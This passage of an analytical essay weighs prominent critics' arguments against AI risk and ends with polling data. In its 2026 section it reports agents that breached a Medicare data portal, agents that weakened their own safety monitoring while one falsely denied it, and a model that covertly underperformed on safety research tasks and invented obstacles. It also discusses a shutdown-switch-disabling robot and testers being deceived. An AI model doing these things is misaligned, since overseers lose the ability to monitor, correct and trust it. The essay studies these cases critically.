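Pinker's best-known example comes from the same interview. For 25 years he had opened his introductory psychology course by showing that AI lacked common sense, and in 2023 he feared that ChatGPT would ruin the lecture. He asked ChatGPT whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon. It answered that nobody had specified this.

Alexander relied heavily on the interview in his letter of October 2026. He accused Pinker of thinking at every stage since GPT-2 in 2019 that AI was unlikely to get much smarter than it already was. As evidence he quoted Pinker's line from 2023, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", and put a graph of steep progress under it. Pinker's sentence continues, "but it will improve". He was predicting slow progress rather than none, so the shortened quotation is unfair to him.

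He still seems to have been wrong about the speed. One common measure is the length, in hours of skilled human work, of the software tasks that the best AI systems complete half the time. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Doubling every seven months multiplies the length by a little over three in a year, while doubling every three to four months multiplies it by eight to sixteen. This is exponential growth in the strict sense, and it has sped up. The measure covers only certain software tasks and requires success only half the time, so the trend does not show that everything else improved as fast.

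People who took AI more seriously than Pinker made big mistakes too. *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) reproduces a comment in which Aaronson admitted that he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had ridiculed the idea that computing power would bring human-level AI, because he thought it could take centuries to work out what to do with that power. According to Williams, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) in a 2022 tournament gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. These forecasters had no stake in playing AI down, but they underestimated it, as the critics did.

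### LeCun's table and Bender's octopus

LeCun made a prediction that was easier to test than Pinker's. In January 2022, on Lex Fridman's podcast, he said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too, and that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down. He concluded that a system trained only on text would never learn it, even if it were "GPT-5000". Text does leave out much that is obvious, but by the following year chatbots could answer questions like this. Perhaps people do write such facts down somewhere, or perhaps they write down enough for a program to infer them.

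In May 2024 LeCun wrote on X that before anyone urgently worked out how to control AI much smarter than us, they needed the beginning of a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. This claim is harder to assess. Cats can't prove theorems, but they can judge a jump to a shelf they have never seen, and they learn to do so without text. If LeCun meant that language models lacked this kind of physical skill, he had a point. As a ranking of overall intelligence, the comparison was already strange in 2024, and it gives little reason to worry less about dangers that involve writing software or designing molecules, which cats cannot do.

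Yann LeCun has not changed his mind much. In May 2026, he said in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* that AI tools were powerful but "still not very good at reasoning", and that the current approach would not produce human-level AI "for quite a while". He correctly noted that AI researchers have a long history of expecting such machines too soon. His company, AMI Labs, is working on systems meant to overcome the reasoning limits he sees, so he regards them as a fault in one design rather than a limit on all machines.

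In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued that a system that learns from text alone cannot learn meaning. They defined meaning as the link between words and what a speaker is trying to get across, which they said text does not contain. They imagined a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways on separate islands. By studying the patterns in their messages, it learns to impersonate one of them well enough for small talk. Then a bear attacks the other castaway, who has only some sticks and asks for help. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick and cannot say anything useful. A year later Bender, Gebru and their co-authors coined the famous term "stochastic parrots" for language models, meaning programs that stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning.

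The octopus story has done badly as a prediction of what a text-trained program will say, since chatbots now give sensible advice about bears. If it is instead a definition, no answer could count against it, because Bender can always reply that the program is only arranging words. To her credit, the argument was only about systems that learn from text alone. Developers now also train models on images and reward them for results, such as code that runs, so her conclusion might be correct about the systems of 2020 and not apply to those of 2026. In any case, working instructions for making a poison are dangerous whether or not the program that wrote them meant anything.

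### Is intelligence one quantity?

One of Pinker's objections could hold even if all of these examples failed. He thinks people who fear superintelligence imagine intelligence as a substance, of which a mouse has a little, Einstein a lot, and a future machine far more. He would define it as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy is intelligent if you are trying to win and stupid if you are trying to throw the game, and it may work under professional rules but fail under college ones. On this view, there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and engineers will build better and better gadgets, none of them good at everything.

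Aaronson admitted he had no definition of general intelligence and offered an example instead. In it, a computer simulates Einstein's brain at a thousand times its original speed. Given the physics of 1904, the simulation would discover special relativity within hours. If simulated copies of other great minds were added and could all talk to one another, ordinary people would soon have little intellectual work left. Aaronson argued that if this would count as superintelligence, then the idea makes sense, and whether anyone can build it is a question for engineers.

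Pinker replied that Einstein was not brilliant in every area, since he had gone wrong on quantum physics and proposed a world government as the remedy for the threat of war. Pinker also doubted that speed would help much, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each added element doubles the number of theories to search, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more elements. Aaronson had a good answer to this. The simulated Einstein already has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the possibilities, and the extra speed adds to that talent.

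Pinker's remaining point, that scientists have to run experiments, is stronger. Faster thinking does not make a particle accelerator or a clinical trial produce data sooner. Suppose a research project takes ten years, six of thinking and four of waiting for experiments. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster cuts the six years to about two days, but the project still takes four years, so it is only two and a half times as fast. More intelligence might reduce the number of experiments needed, but it could not eliminate them all.

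How much the need for experiments limits AI depends on the field. Drug trials involve a lot of waiting and mathematics involves almost none. AI research falls in between, because its experiments run on computers and people can buy more computers. The argument that AI is dangerous also requires only a machine far enough ahead of people in the abilities that would help it win, rather than the all-knowing machine Pinker supposes it needs. MIRI already accepts that experiments would slow such a machine down.

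Alexander's answer in October 2026 began with the common-sense argument that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass human intelligence. He then argued that treating intelligence as a quantity is less naive than it sounds. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call *g* and that underlies IQ tests. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, and across species of primates and birds. Alexander sees the same pattern in successive AI models, where those that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without specific training in these skills.

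This shows that it makes sense to call one model more intelligent than another, and that a better model will probably be better at many things at once. Pinker had partly conceded the point in 2022, when he compared *g* to horsepower, which is a meaningful number for a car even though it doesn't explain how the car moves. A similar measure for AI may be enough for the danger argument, because it could show whether models will overtake people without explaining how they work.

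But a correlation between abilities is only a tendency, so some skills may not improve with the others. The pattern may also end if companies start training their models heavily on some skills and neglecting others. And scores can keep rising without ever passing a particular level. A score that goes from 50 to 75 to 87.5, closing half the remaining gap each time, improves forever but never reaches 100. So even if GPT-9 will beat GPT-6, it doesn't follow that some later GPT will beat people at everything.

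Alexander agrees that progress will level off eventually, but replies that nobody has a good argument for placing the ceiling at any particular height, such as just below human ability. He had already complained in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) about people who answer every rising graph by saying that all exponential curves flatten in the end. He is right that this is no reason to expect the curve to flatten soon. But not knowing where the ceiling is also means not knowing that it is far above human ability. His reply removes a reason for confidence that AI will stop short of dangerous ability, but evidence is still needed to determine how high the ceiling is.

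### What AI did in 2026

In 2022 Aaronson predicted that by the end of the decade people would know far more about what language models could do, including whether they could produce original mathematical proofs. Some evidence had arrived by the autumn of 2026. An internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for moving fluids, as Alexander mentions in his letter. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams reports that others have independently verified the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, including these two.

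These results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models only recombine what people have already written, unless recombining can include finding proofs that people had failed to find for more than a century. The results fit Pinker's view about experiments fairly well, since mathematicians don't need to run experiments.

In May, LeCun said that AI was not very good at reasoning. That claim looks much weaker after the autumn's proofs, unless he meant reasoning about the physical world.

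Mathematics might still be a special case, because its rules are clear and computers can check the answers. Outside mathematics, Williams cites the thousands of previously unknown security flaws that AI systems found in widely used software in 2026. But a machine can check these too, since an attack on a flaw either works or doesn't. The proofs and the software flaws are therefore strong evidence about work that a machine can check quickly, but weaker evidence about work such as running a company, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was right.

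### What is still uncertain

The trend in software tasks leaves open how reliable the models are. A model gets credit for a task length once it succeeds half the time, which is far too low a rate for someone who wants an agent to work unsupervised.

Long tasks are hard partly because small error rates compound. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time and its mistakes are random, it will get five steps in a row right about 86% of the time, but a hundred in a row only about 5% of the time. An agent that can notice and fix its own mistakes will do much better, so progress on long tasks may depend as much on catching errors as on avoiding them.

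It is also unclear how far AI has got in building better AI. Williams cites an assessment by METR, a group that tests AI systems, which found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks almost twice as fast as before. METR thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. This is evidence against the claim that AI cannot help with AI research. It doesn't show that AI can do the research alone, because AI can speed up the work by writing code and running experiments faster, without contributing any of the ideas.

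Williams also argues more generally that people who expect superintelligence within a few years are predicting the biggest and quickest change in human history, and that predictions like that rarely come true. This is a good reason to ask them for strong evidence. But it isn't a claim that AI will lack a particular ability, so nobody can test it as Alexander tested Marcus's questions.

### When a revised claim is a retreat

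Critics have changed their claims as the models improved, which is reasonable in itself. A revision refines the claim if it explains why the old version failed and still rules something out, but it is a retreat if the critic only replaces the failed example and keeps the conclusion.

Marcus could refine his argument about world models by saying that language models needed more than bigger training sets, and that developers have since supplied some of what was missing by having models run code and practise on problems with checkable answers. This version fits his 2020 call for a hybrid and predicts that a model without these additions would do much worse. If he says only that today's models still make mistakes no person would make, he may well be right, but the same was true of GPT-2, and the claim does not help predict what the next model will be unable to do.

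Williams, who calls himself a responsible sceptic, has made the most useful revision. He drops "stochastic parrots" and the prediction, from a 2022 essay by Marcus, that deep learning is about to "hit a wall". He still expects AI to improve itself more slowly than the people he affectionately calls crazy believe, to be more uneven and less powerful when it does, and to change the world more gradually. He also admits that none of his reasons is conclusive and that the crazy people are right about the direction. His claims could be proved wrong, but they would be easier to test if he attached dates to them, because almost any speed could count as "slower than they think".

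Alexander's predictions should face the same test. His claim that each generation of AI will be better than the last is easy to check, and a GPT-9 no better than GPT-6 would be strong evidence against it. His claim that AI will exceed human intelligence "at some point" is much harder to refute, because he gives no date.

Pinker's position needs the most care because it has never quite failed. In 2023 he said that we have, and probably always will have, devices that beat people at some challenges and not at others. That was true when ChatGPT couldn't tell whether Mabel was alive at noon, and it was still true after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It would remain true even if people, or cats, were better at only one task, such as catching mice.

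## Why might a highly capable AI not be dangerous?

Some critics would not fear AI even if it outperformed people at everything. Pinker criticizes people for treating intelligence as a single quantity, which is an argument about capability. His other main arguments are about what a capable machine would do, and he has been making some of them since 2015.

### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

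Pinker wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." In his view, intelligence helps a system reach a goal, but the goal has to come from somewhere else. He attributes despots' desire to rule the world to the way natural selection shaped the human brain. Nobody breeds computers to compete for mates or territory, so he sees no reason why they should want power. He finds it telling that so few prophets of technology imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocent people or dominate civilisation.

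LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued similarly in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that animals evolved a survival instinct, which leads some of them to dominate others, but that AI did not evolve and so has no such instinct. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first PhDs in AI in 1979, told Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* that it was "complete and absolute nonsense" to think machines would wake up, realise that people were exploiting them and wipe out humanity.

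This is a good answer to the robot uprisings in films. But most people who worry about AI already agree with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate. They call this the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. It alarms them because it means that a brilliant machine won't automatically be kind. Some critics expect that it will be. In a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, Melanie Mitchell said she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. But if Pinker is right that intelligence brings no goals of its own, such a system wouldn't necessarily care about those values.

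The main reply to Pinker and LeCun is instrumental convergence, the idea that power may be useful to a machine even if power isn't its goal. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who is concerned about dangerous AI, gave a simple example in a 2019 Facebook argument with LeCun and Zador. A robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and a person might switch it off on the way.

Suppose that delivering the coffee scores 1 and the chance of a shutdown is 1%. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.99. If it disables the switch first, losing 0.001 for the time this takes, its expected score is 0.999. A robot that always picks the higher expected score will disable the switch, even without a survival instinct.

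LeCun answered that an engineer would have to be very foolish to build a robot with that goal and nothing else. If the designers subtract 10 points for touching the switch, the robot will leave it alone. Russell doubts that designers can think of everything they would need to forbid. For example, a robot that locks the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch would still score 0.999.

Critics can use the same numbers, because the robot gains less than a hundredth of a point by disabling the switch. Even a mild aversion to interfering with people would outweigh that. Instrumental convergence is therefore a reason to expect a capable machine to lean towards keeping itself running, but we can't infer from it how strongly. The danger also depends on what the machine can do. Stockfish can't secure its electricity supply, because all it can do is move chess pieces. An agent with a bank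 account and internet access has many more options. Kaplan similarly compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and treats agents as a separate case.

A commenter on the forum post *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, who named two of Pinker's books as all-time favourites, was saddened that Pinker had debated AI for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence. The complaint is a fair criticism of Pinker's 2015 essay, which explains why a machine wouldn't crave power but doesn't rule out that it would find power useful for achieving its goals.

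### Could a brilliant machine misunderstand what people want?

In the best-known thought experiment about AI risk, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. Pinker thinks such a machine is a contradiction, because balancing conflicting goals is part of what he means by intelligence. In a passage reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he says that anything that pursued one goal while ignoring all others would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent it and put it in charge. Andreessen has made the same objection, that the machine in the story is intelligent enough to conquer the world but not to understand what its makers meant.

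Pinker developed the point in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which Popular Science extracted as *We're told to fear robots*. He thinks the story is implausible because it requires people gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but careless enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but can't understand a simple request. In his September letter to Alexander, Pinker still called most such scenarios preposterous, "beginning with the AI paperclip maximiser".

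Language models partly support the argument that a highly capable AI would understand what people mean. In Norbert Wiener's example, a bottle factory followed its program exactly because it had no way to tell what its owner wanted. Chatbots can infer this fairly well, and one asked for as many paperclips as possible would probably ask about the budget. People who feared AI because they expected it to take every word literally should be less afraid now than they were in 2015.

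But a machine can understand a goal without having it. People know that sex exists because it spreads genes, but they still use contraception. A con artist understands what the victim wants better than most honest salespeople do. Pinker's definition of intelligence doesn't rule this out, because a machine could balance conflicting goals superbly even if none of them were ours.

MIRI thinks wrong goals are very likely, and the way developers train AI gives some reason to worry. A model that knows both what its developers meant and what their tests measure will score at least as well by aiming at the tests as by doing what they meant. If it aims at the tests, a better understanding of people would make the problem worse, because the model would also know which kinds of cheating they were likely to notice.

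Pinker's stronger argument is that nobody would put such a machine in charge. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a robot that is told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible and breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. This is convincing for a stupid robot, but one that understood it was being tested would obey the law and pay for the paperclips, so its owners would see no reason to redesign it.

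### Safeguards and checkpoints

Pinker expects engineers to deal with the remaining danger as they usually do, by building systems gradually, testing them and fixing what goes wrong. He likes Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because they just call it building bridges. Russell meant this partly as a criticism of AI researchers, who he thought should treat safety as part of the job but weren't yet doing so.

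Aviation is probably the best precedent for Pinker's view. Flying became far safer over decades in which aircraft grew bigger and faster and carried many more people, largely because engineers investigated every crash. AI might be different because, unlike an aircraft, it could behave more safely when it is being tested than when it is in use. Engineers also have to survive an accident to learn from it, and humanity would probably get only one chance with a hostile superintelligence, as Swoboda and colleagues point out. Much therefore depends on whether weaker systems fail in similar ways to stronger ones, which would give engineers many small disasters to learn from.

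A related argument is that people would have many opportunities to stop. Swoboda and colleagues call it the checkpoints argument and list five decisions that could prevent disaster:

- whether to build a superintelligence at all
- whether to give up control of the resources it runs on
- whether to automate the whole economy
- whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction
- whether to switch it off once it becomes threatening

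Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity because it would depend on us for chips and energy, much as we depend on plants for oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he thought AI posed an existential risk, although his concern was malicious use.

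Several checkpoints are much safer than one if they work independently. If each of five such checkpoints has a 70% chance of stopping a disaster, the chance that all of them fail is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. But one cause could disable them all. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI hides its intentions so well that nobody ever sees a reason to intervene. The chance that every checkpoint fails is then slightly over 20%, and adding five more would barely change it.

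Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would help much once a superintelligence exists. By definition, it would be far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could earn money on financial markets, impersonate people and shape public opinion. This is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the definition. Being much more persuasive than any human doesn't mean being able to persuade everyone of anything, and an AI that had made a fortune would still need people to supply its chips.

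People might also pass the checkpoints willingly. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario that Alexander co-wrote, has an ending in which they do. As Pinker recounts it in his November essay, the AI waits until researchers seem to have solved alignment. It brings cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, then later kills people with biological weapons when they are in the way of its factories and solar panels. The scenario isn't evidence that this will happen, but it shows a weakness in the argument about chips and energy. The AI would depend on people only until robots could do the work, and somebody profits from each step towards that.

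According to Robbins, Pinker still sees that dependence as a safeguard, while Alexander believes people will hand the power over. Neither can prove his view, because each is predicting how people will behave. The record so far is mixed. Governments have kept nuclear weapons under tight control for eighty years, but AI laboratories kept training their largest models after thousands of people signed a 2023 letter asking them to pause for six months.

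The most useful checkpoints are probably the ones before anyone builds a superintelligence, when people can still stop without a fight. But it is hard to know which checkpoint will be the last, and a laboratory would have to stop while its newest model was useful, profitable and apparently well behaved.

### If people are the problem

Some critics think the real danger is human weakness. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, applauds Wiener's early remark that the danger to society comes "not from the machine itself but from what man makes of it". By 1960, Wiener was less reassuring. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey blames "the natural stupidity of believing the hype".

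Swoboda and colleagues turn this into a careful argument. AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, greedy, short-sighted or malicious when they design, use or regulate it. We could therefore reduce the danger by reducing those failings, which we have good reasons to do anyway. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence.

The argument has practical appeal because proper product testing and regulators that can't be bought are worth having whatever you think about extinction, and they would help with misuse as well as with runaway machines. But it holds only if human failings are behind every possible AI disaster, and Swoboda and colleagues suggest a case where that isn't obvious. Several groups of researchers, working separately and sensibly, might each publish a harmless result, and the results might be dangerous in combination. A defender could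 answer that failing to anticipate the combination was itself a human failing. But if everything that goes wrong counts as a human failing, the claim becomes true of every technology and no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

The research that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary becomes useful again once someone names the failing. For example, if a laboratory releases agents without checking whether they behave differently when unobserved, somebody has to work out how an AI might deceive its testers in order to correct that failing.

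Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough. They note that Hinton and LeCun disagree so much about the danger that at least one group of leading experts, possibly the worried one, must be fundamentally wrong.

### What AI agents did in 2026

These arguments were mostly speculative until agents began doing long tasks on real computer systems. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare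 breach* (2026).

On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation.

People who worry about dangerous AI see instrumental convergence here on a small scale. An agent that tries too hard to finish its task, and removes supervision that is in its way, behaves much like Russell's coffee robot. The agent's motive may be benign, but the coffee robot's benign motive didn't make it safe.

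Critics can reply that no agent in these cases is known to have sought power beyond its task, that the known damage was small, and that the company found the problems and published them. Kaplan's list of real worries includes cybersecurity and product liability, and the Medicare breach fits both. According to Robbins, Pinker's proposed safeguards also include liability and payment for harm. A company that has to pay whenever its agent breaks into something has a strong reason to build agents that don't break in.

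The monitoring cases weaken Pinker's claim that a clever machine will do what its makers meant *because* it is clever. The agents may have misunderstood their instructions, which would show that very capable machines can still make elementary mistakes about what people want. Or they may have understood and still not complied, which would show that understanding is not always enough. Neither explanation comes very close to showing that a machine could conquer the world.

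In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles when helping with AI safety research. They gave it matched coding tasks and varied the stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when told the work would make AI more capable, and about 10% when told it would make AI safer. It did not mention that it was holding back. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

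Ethical doubts on the model's part accompanied the drop. Some of the tasks involved teaching other models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought that openly refusing many such tasks would arguably have been right. A critic can fairly say that a model with scruples about helping other models evade monitoring is nearly the opposite of one that seeks to dominate. The doubts might even be a sign that training had given the model some decent values.

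The secrecy is harder to excuse. When a person openly objects to an assignment, the manager can change it or find someone else, but pretending to try leaves the manager with a false idea of what is possible. If a laboratory relies on AI to test whether its next model is safe, an AI that secretly does weak work could make that model look safer than it is. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results. The company did not find the exact cause.

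GPT-6 Astra did worse on some tasks than on equivalent ones because of what the tasks were for. Whether or not it feels anything, this is evidence against the view that a machine has no preferences that could matter. Robbins expresses that view in Rand's voice, saying that a machine "wants nothing" and "was built to please".

The result is also some evidence that the engineers' approach works, because people noticed a problem, designed a controlled comparison and measured the effect. But the model misbehaved often and clumsily enough for staff to notice, and they might have had nothing to investigate if it had been better at lying.

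None of these reports shows how common misbehaviour is. Nineteen cases could come from a thousand runs or a billion, and a company that searches more thoroughly will find more cases. The reports are much better evidence that misbehaviour happens than that it is becoming more frequent.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even very capable AI will change the world slowly and stay under human control. They distinguish between inventing a new method, building products with it, and adopting it in organisations that have to change how they work. Each stage has its own delays. Factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign the whole building around many small motors instead of one big engine.

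The delays are longest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators often insist on caution anyway.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that even a brilliant AI can do only what people allow, so control does not depend entirely on giving it the right goals. Organisations can restrict its access, audit its work, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, as they already do with employees and dangerous machinery. As AI takes over more tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect more human work to consist of supervising it.

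Competition might push companies to supervise less, because a system runs more slowly when a person has to approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that carelessness can be bad for business. Uber and Cruise gave up developing self-driving cars after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo kept expanding. This is a good example for products that the public can see, but it is less reassuring about work inside a laboratory, where customers can't see an accident and so have no reason to take their money elsewhere.

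The slow spread of technology is also weaker protection against the danger that worries Christiano and MIRI. A hospital may take ten years to trust a new system, but an AI company can start using its latest model for research the day the model finishes training. If AI can build better AI in a loop, one early adopter is enough to start it. OpenAI's agents could weaken the company's monitoring only because they had enough access, which suggests that even the people who best understand these systems don't always impose the restrictions Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

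Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their position and narrowed it in one respect. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explained that "normal" doesn't mean trivial or predictable, since electricity was normal in their sense. Later that year, they wrote an article in the magazine Asterisk with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, roughly a system that could do almost any work that people do. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future.

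The original essay seemed to argue that people could live safely alongside extremely capable machines because institutions would absorb them slowly. With this concession, the joint article makes much of that reassurance depend on strong AGI not arriving soon, which is an argument about the limits of AI capabilities. Someone who expects strong AGI in 2028 can accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about factories and hospitals and still be frightened.

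Their advice still holds up fairly well after this concession. Restricting what agents can access would help whether or not AI is a normal technology, and an organisation can start today without settling any argument about superintelligence.

### Fear of a strange future

The economist Robin Hanson suspects that much fear of AI is really fear of how our descendants will differ from us. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he argues that our descendants, whether humans or machines, will have more power than we do and values we would find alien. This has happened before. A medieval farmer would be appalled by much of modern life, yet most of us are glad that medieval farmers could not prevent it. AI may bring the change sooner, but Hanson thinks it would come in any long future.

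He points out that "catastrophe" is ambiguous. Suppose that over the next thousand years people peacefully hand more and more decisions to machines, have fewer children and finally die out, content with how things have gone. Some would call this the worst thing that could happen, others a reasonable way for humanity to end. The definition of existential risk seems to cover this case, so two people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about the risk.

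But most of the warnings are about something faster and more violent than a change in customs. *AI 2027* describes people dying and leaving no descendants. The fact that societies change anyway doesn't answer the fear of being killed. Knowing why people are afraid also doesn't tell us whether the danger is real.

Hanson also thinks it unlikely that one system will suddenly improve itself far beyond all others without its owners noticing, because innovation usually comes from many small advances across many organisations. If he is right, a rogue machine would face rivals nearly as capable as itself, which would make a takeover by one system much harder. Having rivals would help less if many systems had the same fault, as they might if companies trained them in similar ways.

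### If only the speed is wrong

Williams, the responsible sceptic, counts Pinker and Narayanan among those who share his general outlook. He breaks the view he doubts into three claims about the next few years: AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Each claim combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale, and Williams thinks even the best sceptical arguments count only against the speed and scale.

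A slower pace of progress would give engineers more small failures to learn from, governments more time to write rules and rival companies more time to catch up with a leader. Several of the other arguments for calm depend on it, since checkpoints are not much use if people pass them all within a few months.

How long a slowdown would delay highly capable AI depends on how much the pace falls. Suppose the best systems can now complete, half the time, a software task that takes a skilled person a day. For them to do the same with a task that takes a working year, about 2,000 hours, the length of task they can handle would have to double eight times. That would take 32 months at one doubling every four months, 56 months at the older pace of one every seven months, and eight years at one a year. The trend may break down well before then, and a system that completes year-long software tasks half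 the time isn't superintelligent. But a sceptic who thinks superintelligence is several decades away has to expect progress to slow far more than in these examples.

Williams thinks sceptics like him have to accept that the people they doubt may be right, and that this "should weigh heavily on collective decision making". He adds that those people seem to have forecast AI capabilities better than many of their critics. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario in 2021 about how AI would develop up to 2026, and Williams thinks it has held up surprisingly well.

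If a superintelligence's abilities turn out to be as uneven as Williams expects, it would be harder for one machine to outwit humanity at everything, because it would still need people for whatever it did badly. But it would not necessarily be safe to use. A system that was superb at breaking into computers but poor at judging when to do so could do a lot of damage to a hospital, even if it was unlikely to take over the world.

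## How many people fear AI, and what do polls measure?

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, and in September 2026 nearly three-quarters told pollsters they were concerned that it could threaten human survival. Far fewer think AI is likely to cause extinction, and only 6% of voters rank AI among their two most important issues. Critics of these fears and people who share them can therefore both cite polls that support their views.

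Pollsters can measure at least four things:

- general unease, such as whether AI makes people feel more concerned than excited
- worry about a named outcome, such as unemployment or human extinction
- how likely people think that outcome is
- salience, which is how much the issue matters to people beside everything else they care about

A nervous flyer can score high on some measures of fear and low on others. She may dislike flying and worry about a crash whenever the plane shakes, but know that a crash is very unlikely and never think about air safety when she votes.

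### General unease

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people six times since 2021 how they feel about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". These are the results in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026):

| Survey | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
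| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 (3,488 adults) | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Pew changed the wording of its question after 2021. The first version described "artificial intelligence computer programs" that learn tasks people usually do, such as recognising speech, while later versions use only "artificial intelligence (AI)". New wording can change people's answers, which is called a framing effect, but concern hardly moved when Pew made the change. It rose by 14 points in the first half of 2023, when the wording stayed the same, so the rise was probably real. ChatGPT had come out two weeks before the December 2022 survey, and GPT-4, the open letter asking for a pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction followed over the next few months. Pew's data don't show which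 of these events affected concern.

Concern has stayed almost level since then, although AI has become far more capable. But a single question can miss changes in opinion. According to Semafor, the share of Americans who told Gallup and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026, after two years of improving attitudes.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys and finds more negative views of AI than positive ones in all of them. The size of the gap depended heavily on which answers people could choose. In Pew's survey, where people could say they were equally concerned and excited, the concerned outnumbered the excited by more than five to one. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% chose harm while 34% chose good,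 a ratio of about 1.6 to one. So although more Americans dislike AI than like it, Pew's ratio is not a safe estimate of how many more.

Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed seem to have had little effect on this general unease. When the Quinnipiac University Poll repeated its question in September, 53% expected more harm than good from AI (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

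How a poll describes AI can affect its results more than the news does. Early in 2023, only 9% of Americans told Monmouth University that AI would do more good than harm. That April, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) put the figure at 48%. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which may have made people picture something hostile. Rethink Priorities also offered a finer range of answers and recruited people from a website that pays them for online tasks, so the description may not explain the whole difference.

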